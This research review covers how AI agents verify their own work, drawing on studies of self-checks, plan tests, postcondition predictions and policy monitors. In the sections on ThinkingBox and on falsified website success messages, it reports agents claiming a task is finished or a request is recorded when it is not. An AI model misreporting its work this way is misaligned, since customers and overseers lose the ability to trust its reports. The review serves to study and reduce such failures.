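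When a correct checker judged its answers, GPT-4 mostly didn't need to know what was wrong. It did about as well when it tried repeatedly with no feedback as when it was told the verdict before trying again. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of feedback matters little, but the ordinary block puzzles are an exception. Naming the first faulty step in those puzzles raised success from 60% to 87%, a gap too large to be chance.

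The agents that Luo and colleagues tested make the opposite mistake. They accept about 90% of their correct solutions but also almost 40% of their wrong ones. These agents can run a compiler or open a file, whereas GPT-4 could only reread its answer, so the improvement may come as much from outside evidence as from better models. Other work suggests that models have become better judges even without tools. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), a model tested the preconditions of every action in its own plan and revised the plan accordingly, which improved its planning without an outside checker. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), training small models to judge answers made them much more accurate at judging both their own solutions and another model's.

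## What logs and deployed systems show

Many agents check some of their work without being required to, and their logs record when they do. Researchers can therefore compare runs with and without a check. This takes fewer resources than an experiment, but it can make a useless check look valuable.

Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent succeeds on 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, whether or not it checks its work. But it checks 80% of the easy tasks and only 20% of the hard ones, because the hard ones use up its time. In the logs, 74% of the checked runs succeed, compared with 26% of the unchecked runs. The whole 48-point gap arises because the agent checks easy tasks more often. Pooling the logs of strong and weak models can mislead in the same way if the strong ones check more often.

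### Rechecking after the last edit

*CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that repair software by both editing its code and using the running program through the screen. The 105 tasks cover websites, games, mobile apps and the systems that monitor online services (DevOps). In one game, picking up a single item raises the counter from 0 to 2, and the agent has to find and fix the cause. Hidden tests then check whether the repair works.

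Reviewers read 214 of the 2,040 runs in detail. In 116 of these, the agent had access to the screen and changed the code. The reviewers noted whether the agent went back to the program after its last substantial edit, tried the relevant behavior and saw the result before submitting.

| Software | Rechecked after last edit | Did not recheck | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 45.8% succeeded (24 runs) | 5.7% (7 runs) | 1 run |
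| Games | 16.6% (7 runs) | 12.8% (11 runs) | 13 runs |
| DevOps | 68.1% (23 runs) | 5.9% (9 runs) | 0 |
| Mobile | 83.7% (10 runs) | 10.6% (11 runs) | 0 |

The gaps are large except on games, where the reviewers often couldn't tell whether the agent had rechecked. The percentages are also less reliable than they look, because the reviewers examined at most two failures and one success for each combination of model, kind of software and type of access, then weighted the results to represent all the runs. For example, one reviewed success by GPT-6 Astra on the web tasks represents 24 successes.

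Wang, Liang and colleagues call the result an association because task difficulty and model quality may both contribute. They also mention their scoring rule, under which a correct web or mobile repair counts only if the agent looked at screenshots. That rule doesn't explain the gap on web tasks, because the gap is wider, at 61.3% against 5.7%, when only the hidden tests count.

The way runs end probably explains part of it. After a recheck, an agent usually edits the code again if the fault is still there and submits if it is gone. Runs that end with a recheck therefore tend to be those in which the recheck went well. On mobile apps, 19 of the 21 runs included a recheck after some edit, but only 10 included one after the last edit.

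More screen use was not associated with more success. On the web tasks, GPT-6 Astra took a median of 17.5 screen actions in failed runs and 6 in successful ones, presumably because harder tasks required more actions. The reviewers found something left unchecked in 82 of 84 failed runs with screen access and in 36 of 41 successful ones.

In a controlled comparison from the same paper, each model attempted the tasks with and without access to the screen. On the 22 web tasks whose requirements were all in the instructions or the readable code, eight models averaged 23.9% either way. On the 20 such game tasks, they averaged 10.6% without the screen and 10.0% with it. The large gains came on tasks where the running program displayed part of the requirements. If seeing the repaired program caused most of the gap in the table, access to the screen should also have helped on tasks whose requirements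 were available without it.

This is an imperfect test of checking, because agents without the screen could still run the code and agents with it could skip the check. The models also differed in ways the average doesn't show. Half of Claude Sonnet 5's web repairs passed the tests but did not count, because the runs broke the rules on tools or screenshots. GPT-6 Astra solved 12 of the 22 web tasks with the screen and 6 without it. In one task, it fixed a fault in resizing a shape in a drawing program, then dragged the shape outside its frame and found that the selection disappeared. It fixed that too and passed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 fixed the resizing but not the second fault.

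### What a commercial agent's check caught

Dastidar gives the most detailed account of a check inside a commercial product. He is the founder and chief executive of Leni, which sells an AI business analyst of the same name. His team built and tested the agent, and nobody outside the company has repeated the tests. They tested the configuration that serves customers, but on public benchmarks rather than customers' work.

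The main test was SpreadsheetBench Verified, a set of 400 spreadsheet tasks in which every cell of the answer must be right. Leni solved 91.25% of them, compared with 80.25% for Claude Opus 4.6, the model Leni uses for most of its work. The two scores come from different set-ups, since Dastidar took the Opus score from a public leaderboard, where the model had a three-line prompt, rather than rerunning the test.

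A spreadsheet can fail silently because the software library that the agent uses to write formulas doesn't calculate them. Leni's check works as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 edits and saves the workbook.
2. A separate program, LibreOffice, recalculates every formula.
3. The harness reads the new values back from the file.
4. A small model trained for the job compares the values with the task and flags any discrepancy.
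5. If it flags one, Claude Opus 4.6 makes a correction and the small model checks again, for at most two rounds.

Better prompts and tools, together with an instruction for the model to validate its own work, raised the score from 80.25% to 89.75%. The recalculation check added the last 1.5 points, or six tasks. That gain came from adding an independent check to an agent that already checks itself, so the total value of checking could be larger.

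Counting rescues avoids the problem with comparing logs, because each rescue is a workbook that was wrong before the check and right after it. The check ran on 397 tasks:

| | Workbook was right | Workbook was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Check passed it | 357 | 32 |
| Check flagged it | 0 | 8 (6 repaired) |

Leni's check caught 8 of 40 errors (20%), and the agent repaired 75% of those. The agents working at a command line caught about 61% of their errors and repaired about half of those. Leni's rates are based on few cases, so its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 35%.

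A pass from this check is only weak evidence that a workbook is right. About 90% of the workbooks were right before it ran, and 92% of those it passed were right. The check raised no false alarms, so it did no harm. The obvious way to improve it is to catch the errors it missed. If it caught all 40 and the agent still repaired three-quarters of them, the score would rise by another 6 points.

Another of Dastidar's figures casts some doubt on the absence of false alarms. He reports that the agent changed its workbook during the first round of checking on 26 tasks, and that 22 of these passed. His table has only eight flagged workbooks, and he does not explain what prompted the other changes. If some of them followed alarms missing from the table, the check may have flagged correct work.

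Dastidar also tried replacing the small model with Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the workbooks, as the checker. Rescues fell from six to two. He thinks a model tends to justify what it has just written, which fits other studies of self-checking. But the difference is only four tasks between two single runs, and if both versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 29% of the time. The swap also replaced a specialist with a generalist, so it's unclear whether independence or training made the difference. Dastidar says separating them would take a third version, with a general model from another company as the checker.

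The compounding formula predicts that checks help more on longer tasks, but this remains untested. Leni's check appears to add about one point on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that need long chains of tool use. That is no more than it adds on spreadsheets, and even that figure relies on rough internal estimates. It uses the corrected GAIA score of 75.2% for single attempts. The company had published a score of 77.6%, which mixed single attempts with the best of several. Dastidar believed that Leni's GAIA results confirmed the prediction until he found this mistake while preparing the paper.

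### Wrong records after successful calls

Leni's check had to find errors in a file. In business software, the errors are often in a database, and the agent may tell the customer that nothing is wrong. In an example from Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, a traveler asks for a quiet room. The agent finds the booking and replies that it has added the request, but the booking's field for special requests is still empty, which the traveler learns at check-in.

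ThinkingBox runs agents on simulated business software and compares the resulting records with those the task requires. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) used it to test 14 standard models on 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, banking support and consulting. Each model attempted every task 20 times, always starting from the same records. A second language model played the customer and gave details such as a booking reference only when the agent asked.

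Li and colleagues sorted the failed runs by what went wrong. In an average of 10.3% of failures, a call that changes data succeeded but the records ended up wrong, for example because the agent updated the wrong customer. The models fail at very different rates, so the last column gives these cases as a share of all runs.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Tasks solved in all 20 attempts | Failures with a wrong change | Share of all runs |
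|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.3% | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 8.2% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

For o3-pro, an older OpenAI model, the same calculation gives about 22% of all runs. Wrong changes after a successful call are therefore rare in the best models, but they are still a problem for a company that handles thousands of requests a day.

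A much larger share of failures, 79.9%, involved a tool error, a refused action or a failed lookup from which the agent did not recover. For Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the share was over 96%. So in most failures on this benchmark, the replies the agent received contained some warning. In some of these runs the agent carried on as though the action had worked, so the 10.3% may understate how often agents wrongly report success. Li and colleagues caution that their categories describe what is visible in a log and may not identify the cause. Each failed run gets only one label, even if several things went wrong.

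In an earlier analysis in Microsoft's post, which used 12 models, wrong changes accounted for 12.1% of failures and tool problems for 77.5%. The post advises builders to have agents check the state of the records before reporting success. This advice is sensible, but ThinkingBox has not compared agents that do this with agents that don't.

The repeated attempts show that such a check would be most useful on tasks an agent solves only some of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average score, but Opus 5 solved 241 tasks on every attempt, compared with 128 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 solved another 334 tasks on only some attempts, succeeding about 61% of the time. A company can learn which tasks an agent always gets wrong and give them to a person, but it has to check each run of a task the agent solves inconsistently.

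### When a website falsely reports success

ThinkingBox's tools accurately report what they did. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a website does not. They built copies of seven kinds of website, including an email service, a shop and a travel site, and gave agents 519 tasks. Each agent attempted each task twice, once on the normal site and once with a single change that a careful user could work around, such as a slow reply, a decoy record or a false message of success. The researchers scored the attempts using the data stored on the server.

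The changes lowered the average success rate of six browser agents from about 56% to 33%. People attempted 140 of the tasks, and their first-try success rate fell less, from 76.4% to 66.4%.

The false success message had the worst effect. The site displayed a message that the action had worked but did not change the stored data, as with the "Record saved" message in the address task. The agents failed 70% of the 504 runs that included this change. The 70% figure somewhat overstates the effect, since they also failed about 44% of all tasks on the normal sites.

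In one of these runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to the shop. It submitted the return, received the false confirmation and declared the task finished at its fifth step, without opening the order to check that the return was there. On the normal site, the same agent completed the task.

Across all the changed sites, 54% to 85% of the runs that agents declared finished had failed, depending on the model. An agent's claim that it has finished is therefore weak evidence of success when a site behaves unexpectedly. The researchers chose the changes to cause trouble, so these rates don't estimate how often agents are wrong on real websites.

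Yin and colleagues report that in 75% of the six agents' failures, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. The share is about two-thirds if it includes the runs they left out, most of which stopped without a declaration. The agents rarely ran out of steps, so a larger step budget would probably not help much. Yin and colleagues suggest that agents should reread the stored data before finishing, but they did not test an agent that was required to do so.

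An agent that rereads the data would also have to check more than the intended change. In 18% of the classified failures, the agent had made every required change but also altered something it should have left alone. Checking only Rosa Lindqvist's record, for example, would miss an overwritten address in another customer's record.

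## Designs that combine a plan with step checks

A step check needs a postcondition, a statement of what should be true after the action. A programmer can write postconditions as rules for each tool. A model can also write them during the task, as in AutoDW, which edits Word documents without a full plan. A planner can write all of them before the agent starts, because each line of a plan already describes an intended result.

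Writing the statements early also prevents the planner from wording them to accept the agent's mistakes, because it hasn't seen the agent's work yet. Judges of finished runs caught more failures when they described the task before looking at the run, probably for the same reason. But a planner that misunderstands the task may write both a wrong step and a test that the step passes.

### A test for every subtask

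Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, built VERIMAP, in which a strong model plans and a cheaper one does the work:

1. GPT-4.1 splits the task into subtasks and lists what each one needs from earlier ones.
2. It also writes tests for each subtask. A test is either a short Python program or a question for a model to answer.
3. GPT-4o-mini carries out a subtask using tools. It sees its instructions and the earlier results but not the overall task.
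4. The harness runs all the subtask's tests. If any test fails, GPT-4o-mini receives the error message or an explanation and tries again, for up to three attempts.
5. If the third attempt fails, GPT-4.1 writes a new plan based on a record of the failure, and the work starts again. The harness allows up to five plans.

A subtask can take many actions, so these checks are less frequent than per-step checks.

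In one example, the system has to find a value of x that can never solve (1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0, whatever the value of a. GPT-4o-mini rearranged the equation to give a as a fraction, found that the denominator is zero when x is 2 or −2, and answered with both. But at x = −2 the equation holds for every a. The planner's test substituted each answer into the original equation and rejected −2, and the next attempt gave the correct answer, 2. In a simpler design, GPT-4o-mini checked each result against the subtask's instructions, without tests from the planner, and accepted both values.

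Xu, Zhang and colleagues compared the designs on five datasets. The single agents use ReAct and have the same tools as VERIMAP.

| Dataset | Tasks | One agent, GPT-4o-mini | One agent, GPT-4.1 | Plan, no checks | Plan, generic check | VERIMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions about news articles) | 500 | 61.2% | 68.4% | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 164 | 81.1% | 90.2% | 78.9% | 89.0% | 93.9% |
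| BigCodeBench-Hard (harder programs) | 74 | 27.0% | 36.5% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 500 | 90.0% | 91.8% | 57.2% | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| Olympiads (competition mathematics) | 500 | 25.0% | 40.8% | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% |

VERIMAP scored highest on all five, but most of its leads over the GPT-4.1 agent are small. The 4.05-point gain on BigCodeBench-Hard is three tasks out of 74, and the gain on Olympiads is two problems out of 500. Only the 9.8-point gain on MultiHopRAG is clearly too large to be chance, and there the generic check did almost as well as the planner's tests. In the paper's preprint, Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025) say that every result is the average of three runs. However, all seven BigCodeBench-Hard scores in the main comparison, which used only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini, correspond to whole numbers of tasks solved, which would be unlikely for three-run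 averages.

Without checks, the same planner did worse than the GPT-4.1 agent on all five datasets, though that comparison is harsh because GPT-4o-mini does the work in the planned design. Compared with a single GPT-4o-mini agent, the unchecked plan did better on two datasets and worse on three. The largest drop was on GSM8K, where accuracy fell from 90.0% to 57.2%. GSM8K consists of short word problems that hardly need dividing up. Each subtask also goes to a model that can't see the original question, so any detail missing from the plan is probably lost. Adding the checks recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy on GSM8K.

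VERIMAP's tests also trigger the retries. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the design with the generic check got 71.62% of tasks wrong, and the check wrongly passed the same share. It therefore apparently passed every wrong program, and replanning added nothing to the design's score. VERIMAP's tests passed only 17 of its 44 wrong programs, and its score rose from 31.1% with a single pass through the plan to 40.5% with retries and new plans. With a single pass, it would have scored below the GPT-4.1 agent on both BigCodeBench-Hard and Olympiads. Xu, Zhang and colleagues did not test a version that made the same number of extra attempts without the tests, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts alone.

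The tests also raised many false alarms. If the published error rates are shares of all tasks, as the match above suggests, VERIMAP's tests rejected 16 of its 30 correct programs on BigCodeBench-Hard. False alarms accumulate because a subtask fails if any one test fails, and the harness ran about 17 tests per task. On Olympiads, by contrast, about 94% of the wrong final answers had passed the tests.

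The paper shows the cost per task only in charts, with axes marked at 0.1 cents and 1 cent. It describes the increase over a single agent as "on the order of $0.001". GPT-4o-mini's work on the subtasks cost the most, followed by the checks and then the planning. On programming tasks, VERIMAP's checks cost less than the generic ones because running a Python test requires no model call.

The results also depend on the planner. With OpenAI's o3 as planner, VERIMAP solved 68.4% of the Olympiads problems, compared with 58.6% for a single o3 agent. But on HumanEval, it solved 89.0%, compared with 95.5% for the single agent. Xu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a model already does a task well, writing a good plan can be harder than writing the solution.

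### Predicting the result of each action

VERIMAP's checks make a task more expensive, but checks can also make one cheaper. An agent that writes several actions per model call spends less on rereading its history, but the later actions then rest on guesses about what the earlier ones did. Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *As Expected?*, have the model write those guesses down so that the harness can test them:

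1. The model reads the goal, the history and the latest observation. It writes up to five actions, with a short description of the result it expects from each.
2. The harness runs the first action and compares the actual result with the expected one.
3. If they match, the harness runs the next action without calling the model.
4. At the first mismatch, the harness discards the remaining actions, and the model writes a new batch based on the latest observation.

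For text, the harness uses a small model to convert each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists. It then computes the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, and counts a score above 0.6 as a match. For images, a model that can read pictures compares them.

The model can't predict the result of an information-seeking action, such as opening a drawer to see what is inside, so the harness runs these actions without a check. It drops any later action in the batch that isn't information-seeking, because the model chose that action before it had the new information. In one household task, this let the agent use a single call to go to one drawer, open it, go to a second drawer and open that. It found a watch in the second drawer and picked it up in the next call. An agent that took one action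 at a time needed five calls for the same work.

In another task, the agent tried to put a cup into a closed oven and expected the cup to move. The software returned a message that the oven wasn't open. Without checks, the rest of the batch still ran, turning the oven on and waiting while the cup was outside. With the check, the agent stopped after the failed move and opened the oven.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, 271 simulated science tasks in ScienceWorld and 300 household robot tasks in EB-Habitat, where the agent sees images. The ALFWorld score is the success rate, while the other two scores include partial credit. Each cell also shows the amount of text processed, weighted by price, relative to an agent that takes one action at a time.

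| Benchmark | One action at a time | Batch without checks | Batch with expected results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 88.8 (1.00×) | 83.6 (0.57×) | 88.6 (0.65×) |
| ScienceWorld | 89.4 (1.00×) | 82.6 (0.41×) | 88.9 (0.69×) |
| EB-Habitat | 66.9 (1.00×) | 56.6 (0.38×) | 67.8 (0.71×) |

The checks recovered almost everything batching had lost and kept about half to four-fifths of its savings. They did not make the agent more successful than one that looks at every result. Across 28 combinations of model, benchmark and planning method, the average difference in score was 0.05 points, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to +0.43. The combinations share models and tasks, so the true uncertainty is probably larger, but a big loss is unlikely.

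Much of the token saving comes from the exception for information-seeking actions. On ALFWorld with DeepSeek-V3.2, the full method used 2.45 million price-weighted tokens. Without the exception, it used 3.96 million, slightly more than the 3.79 million used when taking one action at a time, and the success rate stayed at 94.8%. Removing the checks altogether cut the tokens to 1.73 million but lowered the success rate to 90.3%, or six fewer completed tasks.

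The threshold of 0.6 matters less. Zhu and colleagues found that success stayed about the same over a wide range of thresholds. Cost rose at both ends, because a loose threshold lets through errors that take work to fix later, and a strict one makes the model replan when nothing is wrong.

A simpler design stops a batch only when the software reports a failure. Checking expected results beat this design by 3.7 points on ALFWorld and 5.2 on ScienceWorld, with one model tested on each. The ALFWorld gain is five tasks, so the results are fairly weak evidence that the predictions catch more than error messages do.

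The checks were also least accurate on errors that no message reported. Two people labelled 300 pairs of expected and actual results from each benchmark. On ALFWorld, the automatic comparison matched their labels every time. On EB-Habitat, it was right in 87% of cases where the action failed outright, but in only 65% of cases where the action ran and the question was whether it had the intended effect.

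In the address task, the agent might expect "the record is saved", and the message "Record saved" would match even if the postcode were wrong. The comparison uses only what the software returns, so it would catch the error only if the agent expected to see the new postcode and the software displayed the stored one. The check also runs after the action, so it can't undo a sent email.

### Checking the plan before the first action

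A harness can also check the plan before the agent acts. In the *Prefix Executability* experiments, a model writes a plan, and a second model call checks that every tool exists, that the arguments have the right form and that each step's stated preconditions hold. The planner revises the plan until it passes. An ordinary agent then carries it out one action at a time. In the comparison design, the agent receives an unchecked plan.

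The experiments measured how far each run got before its first invalid call, meaning one that the software can't carry out, such as deleting a contact without the required identifier. On 200 tasks from the tool-use benchmark ToolSandbox, GPT-5.4 produced these results:

| | Plan not checked | Plan checked first |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with no invalid call | 97 | 187 |
| Success among those runs | about 65% | about 66% |
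| Runs with an invalid call | 103 | 13 |
| Success among those runs | 73% | 15% |
| Success over all runs | 69% | 63% |

The check nearly doubled the number of clean runs, yet the unchecked plan had the higher final success. Both can be true because success comes from two kinds of run. If a share q of runs is clean, clean runs succeed with probability s, and the others recover with probability r, then

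success = qs + (1 − q)r.

The check raised q from 0.48 to 0.94, but that helps only if s is higher than r. With the unchecked plan, runs with an invalid call succeeded slightly more often than clean ones. The software rejects an invalid call and returns an error, so the agent can look up the missing identifier and try again. About a third of the clean runs failed for reasons the check didn't address.

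The unchecked plan succeeded on about 12 more tasks than the checked one, but the 95% intervals for their success rates overlap (62% to 76% for the unchecked plan, 56% to 69% for the checked one), so the check may not have lowered success. On the second benchmark, BFCL, a set of function-calling tasks, both designs succeeded on 94% of tasks, although only 47% of the unchecked runs were clean.

Clean runs matter more when a failed call costs money or when the agent can't undo the steps it took before the failure. A clean run can still contain a silent failure, such as the wrong postcode in the address task, because the software accepts the incorrect call.

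The benefit also depended on the software. On 164 airline and retail customer-service tasks, checking the plan gave no consistent improvement, even in the share of clean runs. In a separate test on these tasks, GPT-5.4 checked each plan for up to five rounds. The share of clean runs rose by 0.6 points (interval −1.8 to +3.0), and each task used about 40,700 more tokens and took nearly three minutes longer. The paper suggests that a customer's replies can make a plan out of date, but it didn't test this.

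### Proving a plan correct and monitoring each call

A model checking a plan can miss errors that a proof would catch, provided the rules the proof relies on are right. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) converts a company's written policy into logical formulas. One airline rule, for instance, allows an agent to cancel a booking only after confirming that the passenger hasn't flown any part of it. A model drafts the formulas and a person corrects them, which took a few hours for each of three benchmarks. The airline policy needed 24 formulas.

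The planner writes its plan in a small programming language with explicit branches, such as "if the booking is less than 24 hours old, cancel it; otherwise refuse". A program called Dafny then tries to prove that every path through the plan obeys the rules and that the plan can't get stuck. For example, it would reject a cancellation plan that never looks up whether the passenger has flown, and the planner would have up to eight retries to fix it. While the agent works, a separate monitor blocks any proposed tool call that would break a rule. After a blocked call, the agent can look for another route in the remaining steps of the plan.

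He, Desai and colleagues added these parts one at a time and tested each version once on 50 airline tasks. They count a run as a success only if the agent completes the task without breaking a rule. Each cell gives the completion rate, then the success rate.

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, not checked | 54% / 44% | 58% / 32% |
| Plan proved against the rules | 56% / 46% | 56% / 32% |
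| Ready-made, proved sub-plans added | 54% / 50% | 62% / 38% |
| Monitor on each call added | 60% / 60% | 62% / 62% |

Proving the plan let the agent complete one more task with GPT-5.4-mini and no more with Gemini 3 Flash, probably because nothing forces the agent to follow the plan. With the ready-made sub-plans, 65 of 68 plans by GPT-5.4-mini passed every proof, yet the agent still broke rules 12 times over the 50 tasks. This matches earlier evidence that agents often drift from a plan in their prompt.

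The monitor added five successes with GPT-5.4-mini and 12 with Gemini 3 Flash. For Gemini, the share of tasks completed didn't change, so the whole gain came from completing more of them without breaking rules. The monitor and the scoring use the same formulas, so the monitor blocks every violation the scoring would count, and the violation rate has to be zero. He, Desai and colleagues corrected some formulas while auditing the results, so the rules may fit new tasks less well.

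The experiment didn't test the monitor with an unproved plan, so it can't show whether the proof made the monitor more useful. He, Desai and colleagues argue that a proved plan helps the agent recover from a blocked call. Completion rates with a stronger model are consistent with this. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks and 90% of the retail tasks with the full system, compared with 64% and 54% without it. But they ran no step-by-step comparison with that model, so the gain could come from the plan, the monitor or the two together.

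On 43 longer jobs involving files and documents, the full system lowered Opus 4.6's completion rate from 30% to 19% but raised the share completed without breaking a rule from 12% to 19%. The paper's claim that safety and usefulness "need not be traded off" therefore holds better for customer service than for these jobs. The system also costs more in conversations, because it writes a new plan after each customer message. With GPT-5.4-mini, an airline task cost 12.5 cents with the system and 3.1 cents without it.

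### A gain that disappeared on new tasks

Researchers who try several designs and report the best one tend to overstate its advantage, because its score is partly due to luck. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, guarded against this by picking the best design on 40 tasks and testing it on another 40. All 80 tasks come from tau-bench, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer.

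The study compared ReAct with two other designs. One makes a plan and has a model verify the agent's actions, and the other asks for approval before irreversible actions. Each design attempted every task twice. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the plan-and-verifier design beat ReAct by three runs out of 80 (3.75 percentage points) on the first half of the tasks, and the two tied on the second half.

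The tie is weak evidence that the designs are equally good. The gap on the second half has a standard error of 7.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 16 points in favor of ReAct to 16 points in favor of the plan and verifier. A real gain would have to be about 22 points, or 2.8 standard errors, to have an 80% chance of being significant in an ordinary test. ReAct completed 18.75% of all its runs with this model, so a gain that large would more than double the success rate. Because the study tested ten claims at once, it used a stricter threshold, which raises the detectable gain to about 26 points.

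A repeat with Qwen2.5-7B had a smaller standard error, 4.1 points, and could have detected a gain of about 12 points, or 13 with the stricter threshold. The measured gain was 1.25 points. To detect a 4-point gain, the size of VERIMAP's lead on BigCodeBench-Hard, the Qwen3-8B test would have needed about 1,200 confirmation tasks instead of 40.

The tasks were also too hard for these models. With Qwen3-8B, all three designs failed in 104 of the 160 combinations of task and attempt, which left little room for one design to outperform another. Xu, Sun and colleagues warn that their result does not prove the designs are equivalent.

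A verifier can end so many runs that any gain in accuracy is lost. In the Qwen2.5-7B logs, the verifier's rejections ended 52 of the 160 plan-and-verifier runs, and only 76 reached a normal end, compared with 118 for ReAct. The plan-and-verifier runs that finished were right more often (24% against 16%), but the design had almost the same number of successes as ReAct (18 against 19). The finished runs may have been the easier ones, so the higher rate doesn't show that the verifier improved the agent's work.

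With Qwen3-8B, the plan-and-verifier design made 176 irreversible calls and used 12% fewer tokens than ReAct, which made 269 such calls. Those counts don't show whether the verifier prevented harmful actions or also blocked necessary ones.
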